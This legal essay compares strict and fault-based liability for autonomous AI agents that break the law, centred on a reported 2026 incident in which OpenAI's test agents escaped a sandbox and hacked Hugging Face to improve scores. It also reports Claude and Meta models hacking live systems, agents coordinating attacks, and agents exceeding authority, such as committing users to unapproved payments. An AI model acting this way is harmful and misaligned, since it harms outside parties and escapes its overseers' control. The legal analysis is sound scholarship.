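# Strict liability and fault-based liability when autonomous agents break the law

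## The question and the standards to choose from

An autonomous agent is a piece of software or a vehicle that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal with little human supervision. Some agents break the law along the way, as when a driverless car runs a red light or a software agent gets into an account it has no right to enter. If a person did this, a court would ask what they meant to do and how careful they had been. An agent has no money to pay a fine and can't be imprisoned, so the court has to look for a company or person behind it and decide whether that party's liability depends on fault. Under fault-based liability, the party is liable only if it intended the wrong, knew of it, or took too little care. Under strict liability, it is liable because the wrong happened, without proof of intent or carelessness. Legal systems use both standards, in several grades.

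### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. No person had told them to. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. It ran the test in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the internet, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. Agents got out of the sandbox, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke in to look for it. They stood to gain a better score, and OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

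According to OpenAI's later technical report, agents reached the internet from 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's live systems from 11 to 13 July. They ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets there, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into four accounts on other companies' services. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

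Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that had found a way to communicate, of which about 700 joined the attack. They also found that agents joined even though they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports Hugging Face's corrected count of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

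The known losses are mostly the work of responding to the incident. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists rebuilt machines, replaced credentials and outside forensic specialists, but gives no costs. It reports no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack*, wrote that about a third of the company's systems were rebuilt. The disclosure mentions rebuilding only the compromised machines, so the larger figure is best treated as unconfirmed.

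The weeks before the intrusion matter legally as much as the intrusion itself. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to the hacking test and advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service, so they took it offline and applied fixes. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet seen the significance of agents communicating with one another, but concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

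OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three cases in which one of its Claude models had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the cases to a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that supplied the test environment. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but they did. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a live system and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that its target was live but reasoned its way back to believing everything was simulated. An internal research model stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. SecurityWeek has since reported a fourth case, from January 2026, that the search had missed.

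Meta followed on 5 August, disclosing that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked an organisation that Meta did not name, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). In a statement carried by Shepparton News, Meta pointed to a misconfiguration by Irregular, the same testing firm.

The Australian cases are harder to dismiss as hacking tests that leaked than the earlier ones. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* reports that on 18 June an agent researching public spending on medicines got into a portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, add that the agents accessed no individual's medical records and that the government learned of the breach almost three months late. OpenAI apologized in *How we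 will do better for Australia* (2026). These cases show that an agent can also commit a violation while doing a harmless errand, which is what most people will use agents for.

### Who answers, for what, and in which kind of case

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the OpenAI incident, they would read something like a criminal indictment with a confession. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes the remark but points out that nobody at OpenAI directed or suggested the hack. Ohm's substitution adds a guilty person to a case that involves only a company and its software.

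An agent may involve three parties: the developer, who builds and trains it; the operator (many statutes say "deployer"), who puts it to use; and the user, who gives it a task. OpenAI was both developer and operator in July, and there was no outside user, so the roles in that case are unusually simple. In the Anthropic and Meta cases, an outside firm helped run the tests. Commercial products can divide the roles among many more parties. A business may build an agent on a freely available model, run it on a cloud company's machines and sell it to a customer who types in a request. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies which host and deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

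That remark comes from Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, which also describes a much smaller incident. A user in Australia asked an AI agent to get a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed someone who already had a place.

The booking agent shows the difference between a violation and a harm. A violation is conduct that breaks a criminal, regulatory or civil rule, whether or not anyone loses by it. Breaking into the booking system would be a violation even if the agent found no place to take. If the agent instead took the last place lawfully, the next customer would be worse off, but there would be no violation. The 2026 incidents included violations with little visible harm. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed that Claude had been in their systems. A legal rule that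 only compensates losses will do little about such cases, however serious the conduct.

Whether harm matters depends on the kind of proceeding. The details differ between countries, but the usual pattern is as follows.

| Kind of liability | Who brings the case | What that party must prove | What the court or agency can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | A public prosecutor | Every element of the offence, including any required mental state, beyond reasonable doubt | A conviction and a fine; prison for individuals |
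| Regulatory | A government agency | A breach of the rule, usually as more likely than not; many rules require no mental state | Money penalties, orders to change or stop a practice, loss of a licence |
| Civil | The injured party | The wrong and, for damages, usually a loss that it caused, as more likely than not | Damages; an order to stop |

The same event can lead to all three. Hugging Face reported the July intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible, and it could sue for its costs. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents, a request that may point to action under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime law. Some of the lawyers and officials Johnson interviewed want the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, to treat such hacks as an unfair or deceptive trade practice. That would avoid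 a problem with the main US hacking statute, which requires prosecutors to show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

### From purpose to absolute liability

The standards run from the hardest for the accuser to prove to the easiest. The usual reference for the criminal standards is the Model Penal Code, a template published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Many US states have drawn on it. The Code defines four mental states, and proof of a more serious one always satisfies a requirement for a lesser one. A court considers the defendant's mental state separately for each element of an offence. In a computer break-in, those elements include the access and the lack of permission.

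Suppose a company operates a booking assistant. A customer asks for a place in a full class, and the assistant breaks into the gym's booking system, deletes somebody's reservation and takes the place. These facts stay the same under each standard, but what the company's managers wanted, knew or did changes.

Under the Code, a person acts with purpose when their conscious object is to engage in the conduct or cause the result. A manager who had the assistant built to break into booking systems meets this test, but one who only wanted customers to get into their classes does not, because the break-in was not their conscious object.

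Knowledge requires less, because the manager need not want the break-in. The manager must be aware that the conduct is of the forbidden kind, or practically certain that the forbidden result will follow. For example, a manager might read the logs, see that the assistant breaks in every time a class is full, and leave it running. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argued to Johnson that after a second or third incident AI companies can no longer claim not to know what their agents can do. That seems right, but knowing that an agent can break in is much weaker than being practically certain that it will, and the Code has a different name for the weaker state.

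Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, where doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. Here the manager has a test report showing that the assistant sometimes breaks in when a class is full, and launches it anyway. The risk must be unjustifiable, and one that might be worth taking to dispatch an ambulance is not worth taking for a spin class. AI developers use the word differently. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) uses "recklessness" to describe its model's willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Finding that a model is reckless in this sense does not establish that anyone at the company consciously took a risk.

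Criminal negligence does not require awareness of the risk. It applies if the manager did not perceive the risk but should have, and the failure to perceive it was a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take. An operator that released the assistant without testing it, after a summer of headlines about agents hacking strangers, would run some risk of being found criminally negligent.

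Civil negligence requires only ordinary carelessness, not gross negligence, but the claimant must also show that the carelessness caused a loss for which the law gives damages. Suppose the company tested its assistant thoroughly, but only on classes with free places, when a reasonable operator would also have tested it on a full one. The gym might then recover the cost of repairing its system. The person who lost the place might recover the price of a class, which is hardly enough to justify hiring a lawyer.

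Under strict liability with a due-diligence defence, the accuser has to prove only that the break-in happened and that the company is the party the rule names. The company escapes liability if it proves that it took all reasonable care. This standard will often give the same result as negligence when the evidence is complete. The results differ when the evidence is incomplete, because the side with the burden of proof loses. In cases involving AI agents, the developer holds most of the evidence. To study the July intrusion, Wijk and colleagues worked for six days on OpenAI's premises from transcripts that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from what they published. They report that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. An ordinary claimant could not count on such access without a court order.

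Absolute liability removes the defence of reasonable care. A company that tested on full classes, monitored every run and blocked everything its engineers could think of is still liable, and its precautions can at most reduce the penalty. Many lawyers call both this standard and the previous one "strict liability", so it helps to check whether the defence is available before arguing about whether strict liability is fair.

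For claims against AI developers, existing law is probably closer to negligence than to strict liability. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove negligence while norms for reasonable AI safety practice are still forming.

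The question is who should be liable when an agent breaks the law, and under which of these standards. A court or prosecutor starts with whose act it was, since the agent itself cannot be held liable. If the charge is a crime that requires a guilty mind, they must then consider whether anyone had one, and whether it helps the accused that nobody knew the conduct was illegal. Some offences require no fault, so the court must decide whether this is one of them. An injured party who sues can try to show negligence or a defective product, or look for a rule that imposes liability without either. Legislators can change any of these rules, and can look to road law, which already has to deal with driverless cars that break traffic rules. Before they write a standard into a statute, they need some idea of what each one would lead a developer to do before release, and whether the evidence bears that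 out. They may reasonably want one standard for a stolen seat in a fitness class and another for an intrusion like the one in July.

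## Deciding whose act it was

The law has several ways to connect an agent's act to somebody who can pay for it. Most are based on older relationships, such as that between employer and employee. These methods differ in what the accuser must show and often lead to different defendants.

| How the law classes the agent | What the accuser must show | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | That the user did the act by means of the software, with whatever fault the rule requires | The person or company using it |
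| Employee | A wrong by the agent, committed in the course of its work | The employer, even if it did nothing wrong itself |
| Independent contractor | A wrong by the contractor; to reach the client, usually that the client was careless in choosing or supervising it | The contractor; the client only for its own carelessness |
| Product | A defect that caused the harm | The manufacturer, and often the seller |
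| Legal person | Every element of the wrong, committed by the agent itself | The agent, out of whatever assets it has |

Suppose a booking assistant breaks into a gym's system. If the law treats the assistant as the customer's tool, the customer is the intruder, which is hard to accept when they only asked for a spin class. If it treats the assistant as the booking company's employee, the company pays. If it treats the assistant as a defective product, the claim is against the developer.

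### Treating the agent's output as the company's own

US law starts from the tool view. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006) classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Criminal law has a similar rule for people: an adult who sends a small child to carry goods out of a shop has committed the theft. Both rules work well when the person held responsible wanted the act. Nobody at OpenAI wanted agents inside Hugging Face's systems, so a court would have to attribute to the company an act that nobody there chose. Courts have already treated words as a company's own when nobody there chose them.

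The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Just after Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's website chatbot told Moffatt that travellers could claim the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The airline's policy ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is the tribunal's summary, though people often attribute it to Air Canada. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the website and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

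Moffatt still had to show fault, because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but it did not say what care would have been enough. Air Canada had given the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The tribunal reasoned mainly that customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another. That reasoning would apply to almost any wrong answer, so the fault requirement still formally applied but had little effect.

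A German court has since dropped the fault requirement, at least for one remedy. In May 2026 the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop showing certain AI-written search summaries about a publishing house and its subsidiary. Someone had searched for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam", a term Google's autocomplete had suggested. The summary began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and ties to dubious firms. None of the web pages it cited connected the publisher to those firms.

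German law distinguishes a direct interferer, who causes an infringement, from an indirect one, who contributes to someone else's. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that an ordinary search engine is an indirect interferer and becomes liable only after someone notifies it of a manifest infringement. The Munich court classed Google as a direct interferer because the summary was new text and only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. The court also worried that some victims would have no one to sue if Google had to act only on obvious violations, since the cited websites had not made the accusations.

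The court said that this kind of liability does not depend on fault. But the remedy was an interim order to stop, backed by fines of up to €250,000 per breach. The publishers did not get damages, which ordinarily require intent or negligence under German law. The court also did not decide whether Google's duty to check a summary begins only with a complaint, because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's own form.

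Google said it would appeal, Security Management reported. It looks premature to see the ruling, as Vetrugno does, as part of a convergence with decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court declined to attribute AI summaries to the search operator, reasoning that users understand them as digests of other people's websites. The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) contrasts the two decisions. The Berlin claims concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so both decisions could stand, but they conflict on whose words the summaries are. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which may settle the question.

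Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code bars the defence that an AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of the bill, calls the measure largely preemptive because no court had yet tested such a defence.

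TechNet, a lobby group of technology executives, objected that the bill would create strict liability, but the final text does not support that. As printed in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, it lets defendants bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A plaintiff who sues in negligence must still prove negligence. The statute may change less than either side expected. A company can't argue that its agent acted on its own, but it can use much of the same evidence to argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. The statute also covers only civil claims for harm, so it doesn't apply to prosecutions or to break-ins that cause no harm.

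### The agent as employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired carefully and supervised well. This liability is strict for the employer. The claimant must show that the worker was an employee and committed a wrong within the scope of employment.

An act can fall within the scope of employment even if the employer forbade it. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver blocked a rival's bus against the company's orders, and the company was liable because the driver was trying to win passengers for it. Under the modern American test, an employee leaves the scope of employment by pursuing an independent course of conduct that isn't meant to serve any purpose of the employer. The July agents would probably have been within the scope of employment if they had been employees, because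 they broke into Hugging Face to do better on a test that OpenAI had set them.

Other cases would fall outside the doctrine. In the 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that a user sends to buy party supplies and that defrauds a stranger in an unrelated exchange. Holding the user or developer liable for that fraud would stretch the doctrine a long way. Ramakrishnan also points out that a model no longer acts on its developer's behalf when strangers download it and run it on their own computers. Similarly, a charity that trains a young person for work is not liable for what they later do while working for someone else.

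The requirement of an underlying wrong is harder to apply to software. If a delivery driver hits a pedestrian despite driving with all due care, the driver has committed no tort and the employer owes nothing. Software has no legal duties, so strictly speaking it never commits a tort for which an employer could be liable. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, identify a related problem: an agency relationship requires both sides to agree, and a language model can't.

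In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), Anat Lior proposes treating the AI as an agent in law anyway, by analogy with employment. The system carries out tasks for someone who directs it and profits from it, and it can't compensate anyone itself, so the principal should pay without proof of fault. Instead of requiring an actual wrong by the agent, the court would ask whether the conduct would have been a tort if the system had been a legal person. Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, adds an argument about incentives in *AI and Liability* (2026), asking why a company would go on hiring human writers, lawyers or doctors if replacing them with AI also got rid of the liability for their mistakes.

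Ramakrishnan accepts part of this. A system that pursues ends in the service of its goals has intentions in the relevant sense, so a court can ask whether its conduct would have been an intentional tort. Carelessness is harder to judge, because courts compare a person's conduct with that of a reasonable person, and there is no settled equivalent for a machine. Some scholars propose a statistical baseline, such as comparing a diagnostic model's error rate with that of competent doctors. But if most competent doctors use the same model, the model can never fall below the standard. For a general-purpose agent, it is unclear what the comparison should be. If an AI household assistant malfunctions and the house burns down, there is no human with quite the same job to compare it with. A court would also have no principled way to decide whether to compare it with agents that share its architecture,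 its computing power or its tasks.

Ramakrishnan's deeper objection is that the employee analogy directs attention to the wrong party. For example, a model might tell a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible because it relied on a database that its developer supplied. The model may have behaved reasonably, but the case should depend on whether the developer was careless in choosing the database.

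This objection to vicarious liability is strong for accidents but much weaker for violations like the July intrusion. In those cases, a court can ask whether the access was authorized and whether the agent was trying to get in, without deciding what a reasonable machine would have done. Vicarious liability would also cover some losses that negligence doesn't, as Ramakrishnan concedes. If an agent defrauds a stranger to keep its user's business profitable, American negligence law will often give the victim nothing, because it rarely imposes a duty to avoid purely financial loss. Vicarious liability for the agent's "fraud" would fill that gap. Ramakrishnan would rather extend negligence, which could also reach a testing firm or data supplier that nobody could plausibly call the agent's employer.

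### Dividing liability by who planned what

A client who hires an independent contractor specifies the result and leaves the method to the contractor. People use agents in a similar way, and Yao (2026) builds a theory of liability on this arrangement in *Acting with AI*. The theory sorts each harmful step by how the human and the system shared the planning.

If the user controls every step, the AI is a tool and the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply. If the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, the user is like a contractor's client. If the AI gives advice and a human carries it out, as when a lawyer files a brief that cites invented cases, fault depends on whether the system showed how uncertain it was and whether the human checked. If the agent drifts, replacing the user's goal with one that nobody gave it, the user is not liable and the developer is strictly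 liable for a design defect. Yao compares this drift to an employee abandoning the job for a personal errand, which lawyers call a frolic.

A court would choose between these by reading the interaction log and asking whether a human had set an overall goal, whether a chain of subgoals connected that goal to the harmful step, whether the agent had permission to take that step, and whether it took a high-risk step without asking for confirmation.

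One of Yao's cases concerns Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While Heyneman slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The organisers threatened to bar Heyneman, who ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao treats this as a contractor case because the sponsorship was an unauthorised means to an authorised end. Heyneman neither chose nor approved the payment, and a general request for access should not authorise a five-figure commitment. The developer, the tool provider or the company deploying the agent may be liable if the system had no spending cap or confirmation step. Heyneman would bear more of the loss if the agent had been knowingly given blanket authority to pay.

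The result is sensible, but it doesn't follow from contractor law. When a human contractor commits a wrong, the contractor pays. Here the contractor is software, so Yao holds the developer liable instead, arguing that the developer resembles a firm that gave a contractor dangerous tools without limiting their use. That choice about who should pay needs its own defence.

This classification also decides whether fault matters. Under Yao's scheme, the July intrusion would probably not count as drift, because a chain of subgoals connected the break-in to the test. OpenAI's liability would then depend on its controls. If the agents had broken in for a purpose unrelated to the test, OpenAI would be strictly liable, even if its precautions and Hugging Face's losses were the same. The developer usually holds the log, so Yao would have courts count missing or selective records against whoever controlled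 the logging.

### Making the agent answer for itself

The remaining possibility is to make the agent the defendant. Gabriel Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, argues that a crime requires only certain conduct and a certain mental state, and that there is no good reason to exempt a system that shows both, especially since courts already convict corporations, which have no bodies or feelings. Hallevy also adapts the punishments, replacing the death penalty with deletion and prison with a period out of service.

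In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch consider punishing an AI when it does something criminal and no identifiable person is to blame. They argue that punishment could express condemnation on the victims' behalf and deter developers, who would not want to lose a valuable system. They do not think the idea is incoherent, since the law already attributes mental states to companies. But they reject it because it would require radical legal changes and could have serious drawbacks. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability.

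The July case supports their conclusion. If the unreleased research model had been deleted, OpenAI would have lost a project and Hugging Face would have received no compensation. Deletion also would not obviously deter other models, unless their developers trained them to respond to the threat.

Personhood in civil law has had more official attention. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Victims would have a single defendant, and if the law required each agent to have insurance or a fund, they could collect without working out which of the many companies involved was at fault. Without enough money behind it, though, an electronic person could let a company avoid its liabilities. If the British Columbia tribunal had accepted that Air Canada's chatbot was a separate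 legal entity, Moffatt would have had a good claim against a defendant that couldn't pay.

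## Testing for intent or knowledge

Even after a court attributes an agent's act to a company, a prosecutor must prove any mental state the offence requires. This can be hard under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, which Congress passed in 1986 with human intruders in mind. Most of its offences depend on what the intruder meant to do.

### What a hacking prosecution requires

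The offence that best fits the July intrusion is intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and thereby obtaining information. "Protected" covers practically any machine connected to the internet. Under the Justice Department's charging policy, *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, prosecutors should be ready to prove that the defendant was aware of the facts that made the access unauthorised.

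| What the prosecutor must prove | The July intrusion |
|---|---|
| A person accessed a protected computer | Agents ran commands on Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI, as a company, counts as a person. |
| The access was unauthorised | Hugging Face had given no permission. |
| The access yielded information | Agents downloaded private code, credentials and some internal data. |
| The person meant to access the computer | No evidence has emerged that anyone at OpenAI meant to. |
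| The person knew the facts that made the access unauthorised | OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents on 20 July, a week after it ended. |

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, made it more complicated to prove who accessed a computer when it decided *Amazon v. Perplexity* in August 2026. Perplexity makes a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for its users, and Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the trial court had granted an injunction because Amazon had refused permission, regardless of what its customers had agreed to. The appeals court lifted the injunction, reasoning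 that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's conclusion that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also worried that Amazon's theory would expose ordinary users to prosecution.

This reasoning is unlikely to help OpenAI on access. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the result depended on how Perplexity had built its product, and a court might decide differently if an agent contacted someone else's servers without going through a user's device. The July intrusion had no outside user to whom a court could attribute the access. The ruling helps OpenAI more on intent, because if an agent is only a tool, its aims are not the intent of any person the statute covers. According to Stockopedia, one of the judges, John Hinderaker, asked at the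 hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", but the court did not need to answer that question to decide the case.

Under the Justice Department's policy, prosecutors can prove a defendant's awareness with security measures meant to keep the defendant out, clear warnings, or the defendant's own statements. In the July transcripts, agents made statements of this kind, recognising that the attack was out of scope, but no employee did. This difference matters greatly when Paul Ohm replaces "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee", because US law makes a company criminally liable for a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If an employee had done what the agents did, the prosecutor would have nearly everything needed to convict OpenAI.

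Under Ohm's substitution, the employee wouldn't be guilty in every incident. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) notes that some of Anthropic's prompts had told the models that their environment was simulated. An employee who believed this would not have known the facts that made the access unauthorised. An employee who, like Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that the system was live and carried on would not have that excuse.

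OpenAI might also invoke the policy's exception for good-faith security research, since it was measuring hacking ability. The exception covers people who enter a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and who take care to avoid harm. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems to do better on a test, so the exception fits badly.

### The dispute over the Act's reach

Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer-crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands. Bailey also doubted that an amendment would help much, because laws of this kind are supposed to be neutral about technology. Techdirt describes a general consensus that the companies probably did not violate the Act, partly because no human decided to break in.

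Some lawyers disagree. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, argue that a company that switches off safeguards and leaves a capable model with a route to the internet could face both prosecution and civil claims. They also cite an executive order of June 2026 that directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to access computers illegally. The order may make prosecutors more willing to try a novel legal theory, but it can't remove an element of the offence.

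*Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the Trump administration's argument that existing liability law works better than new rules. It also reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, that current law may leave nobody liable when an agent does what would be a crime for a person. Weil's warning is plausible for crimes that require intent or knowledge, but it is too broad if it includes civil claims, since negligence doesn't require anyone to have wanted the harm.

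Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes a version that involves more people. A user gives an agent a lawful goal and a credit card. The agent goes beyond its instructions and hires people through a gig-work platform, each of whom unknowingly performs a harmless-looking part of a crime. When a guilty person directs an innocent helper, criminal law can usually hold that person responsible, but here the directions came from software.

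The main reply to Weil is Elimu Kajunju's argument that after several incidents a company can no longer say it did not know. Anthropic's search, which found three break-ins in 141,006 test runs, makes this argument more persuasive than it first appears. If nothing changed and the cases were independent, another batch of that size would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one break-in. A company testing on that scale could be nearly certain that an agent would break in somewhere, even though any single run would almost certainly be harmless.

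Courts are wary of treating this kind of statistical certainty as knowledge. A firm that builds enough skyscrapers can be practically certain that some workers will die, but nobody would say that it knowingly kills them. The American Law Institute's current restatement of tort law therefore advises applying the "substantial certainty" test for intent only when the harm is to a particular victim or to a small class of potential victims in a localised area. The hacking statute raises a similar difficulty because it requires the defendant to be aware of facts about the specific access in question. Repeated incidents are good evidence of recklessness because they show that a company knew of a risk, but they do not show that anyone knew an agent was inside Hugging Face.

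A case now before a California court may test how much knowledge liability requires. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI under the state's computer-crime law. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), the nonprofit is seeking no damages, only an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

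The California law covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the nonprofit relies on section 1714.46, which bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously. That may defeat the argument that the agents, not OpenAI, did the hacking, although the section refers to harm "to the plaintiff" and the plaintiff here is not Hugging Face. The plaintiff still has to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. The court may have to decide whether that is enough, or whether OpenAI also had to know where the agents had gone.

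### What the programmer knew

When a program follows rules that somebody wrote, a court can look for the mental state of the person who wrote or commissioned it. In 2011 Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, commissioned two programs that placed large orders and cancelled them before anyone could trade on them. This practice, called spoofing, moves prices by creating a false impression of supply or demand. The programmer testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to work like a decoy. A jury convicted Coscia in 2015, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Coscia* (2017). Although software had placed every order, Coscia could be convicted because he had asked for software that would place and cancel orders in this way.

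*Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore civil case, concerned a program whose author had not foreseen the events in dispute. B2C2 used the program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut the exchange off from outside prices, and B2C2's program sold ether for bitcoin at roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. To defend the reversal under the law of mistake, it had to show that B2C2 had known the other side was trading under a mistake, even though computers made the trades on both sides.

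The Court of Appeal looked at what B2C2's programmer knew between writing the program and the trades. The programmer had included a price of ten bitcoin per ether in case the market ran short of orders, but had not foreseen that traders would accept it by mistake. B2C2 therefore won. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of such trades. He thought the mistake would have been obvious to that trader.

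The majority's approach makes sense for the program in that case, which always gave the same output for the same input and could do only what its author had programmed it to do. Nobody wrote a rule telling OpenAI's agents to look for test material at Hugging Face. The nearest equivalent to the programmer's knowledge would be what OpenAI's staff learned while training, testing and monitoring the models. They knew that agents had been getting out onto the internet, but apparently not that any of them would attack Hugging Face. In *Coscia*, by contrast, the program was designed to carry out the illegal conduct.

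The Random Darknet Shopper is an intermediate case between an agent that follows a written rule and one that has learned its behaviour. In 2014 the Swiss art group !Mediengruppe Bitnik gave a bot $100 in bitcoin a week to buy a random item from an illegal online market and have it posted to a gallery in St. Gallen. The purchases included ten ecstasy pills. Prosecutors seized the exhibits in January 2015, then returned everything except the pills. They brought no charges because they accepted that the artists had a reasonable purpose in provoking public debate. Lagioia and Sartor use the bot in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law* (2020) to examine how far an artificial system could meet the conditions for criminal liability.

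The artists had chosen a market full of drugs and a bot that bought at random, though not the ecstasy itself. Under the Swiss criminal code, a person acts intentionally if they think a result possible and accept it. Lawyers call this *dolus eventualis*, and it covers much of what counts as recklessness under the Model Penal Code, so the gap that Weil describes is narrower in countries with this rule. But someone who sees a risk and genuinely trusts that it will not materialise has not accepted it. The rule might therefore not reach OpenAI, whose staff could say that they trusted the sandbox and the fixes they had made.

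### Pooled knowledge and wilful blindness

Large companies divide knowledge among many people, and some courts have combined that knowledge when deciding what a company knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing over several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to file the reports the law required. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved, since otherwise a company could avoid knowing things by dividing up the work.

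Pooling employees' knowledge would help a prosecutor show what OpenAI knew before the intrusion. One team knew of the escape in May, on-call staff knew of the alert in June, and responders knew of the takeover in July. On this approach, the company knew that agents being tested for hacking ability kept escaping and taking over systems. But pooling can only combine facts that at least one employee knew, and there is no sign that anyone knew about the Hugging Face intrusion in time.

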